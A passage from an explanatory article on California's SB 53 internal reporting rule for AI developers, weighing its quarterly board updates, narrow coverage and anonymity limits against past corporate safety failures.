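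SB 53's quarterly rule addresses a weakness in several of the cases. Michael Millikin, GM's general counsel, heard about a lawsuit only if it was expensive or if somebody chose to tell him. Under the rule, a qualifying report must reach the company's officers and directors whatever a manager thinks of it. A director who later claims not to have known about the report will have to explain why the quarterly update didn't inform them.

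The law's protection is narrow. The internal channel is for employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a contractor or a member of the communications team may not qualify. The report must concern either a danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act itself. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It would probably not have covered the reviewers who were worried about the Tumbler Ridge user, although other Californian laws protect some employees who report illegal conduct.

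Three months is also a long time at an AI developer. If the evaluator in the invented case had used the channel a week before the launch, the directors might not have read the report until eleven weeks after the launch. The law sets a minimum, so a company could promise to pass urgent reports to a director within a day. Anonymity is also hard to protect, because only two or three people may know about a particular test result, and a manager could easily guess which of them had complained.

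Such a channel helps only people who recognise a warning and believe that the company is ignoring it. Rodney Rocha, who wrote an email about the pictures of Columbia's wing but never sent it, might have used one. The OpenAI staff who let the hacking test continue on 27 June probably would not have, because they apparently saw no reason to stop it.
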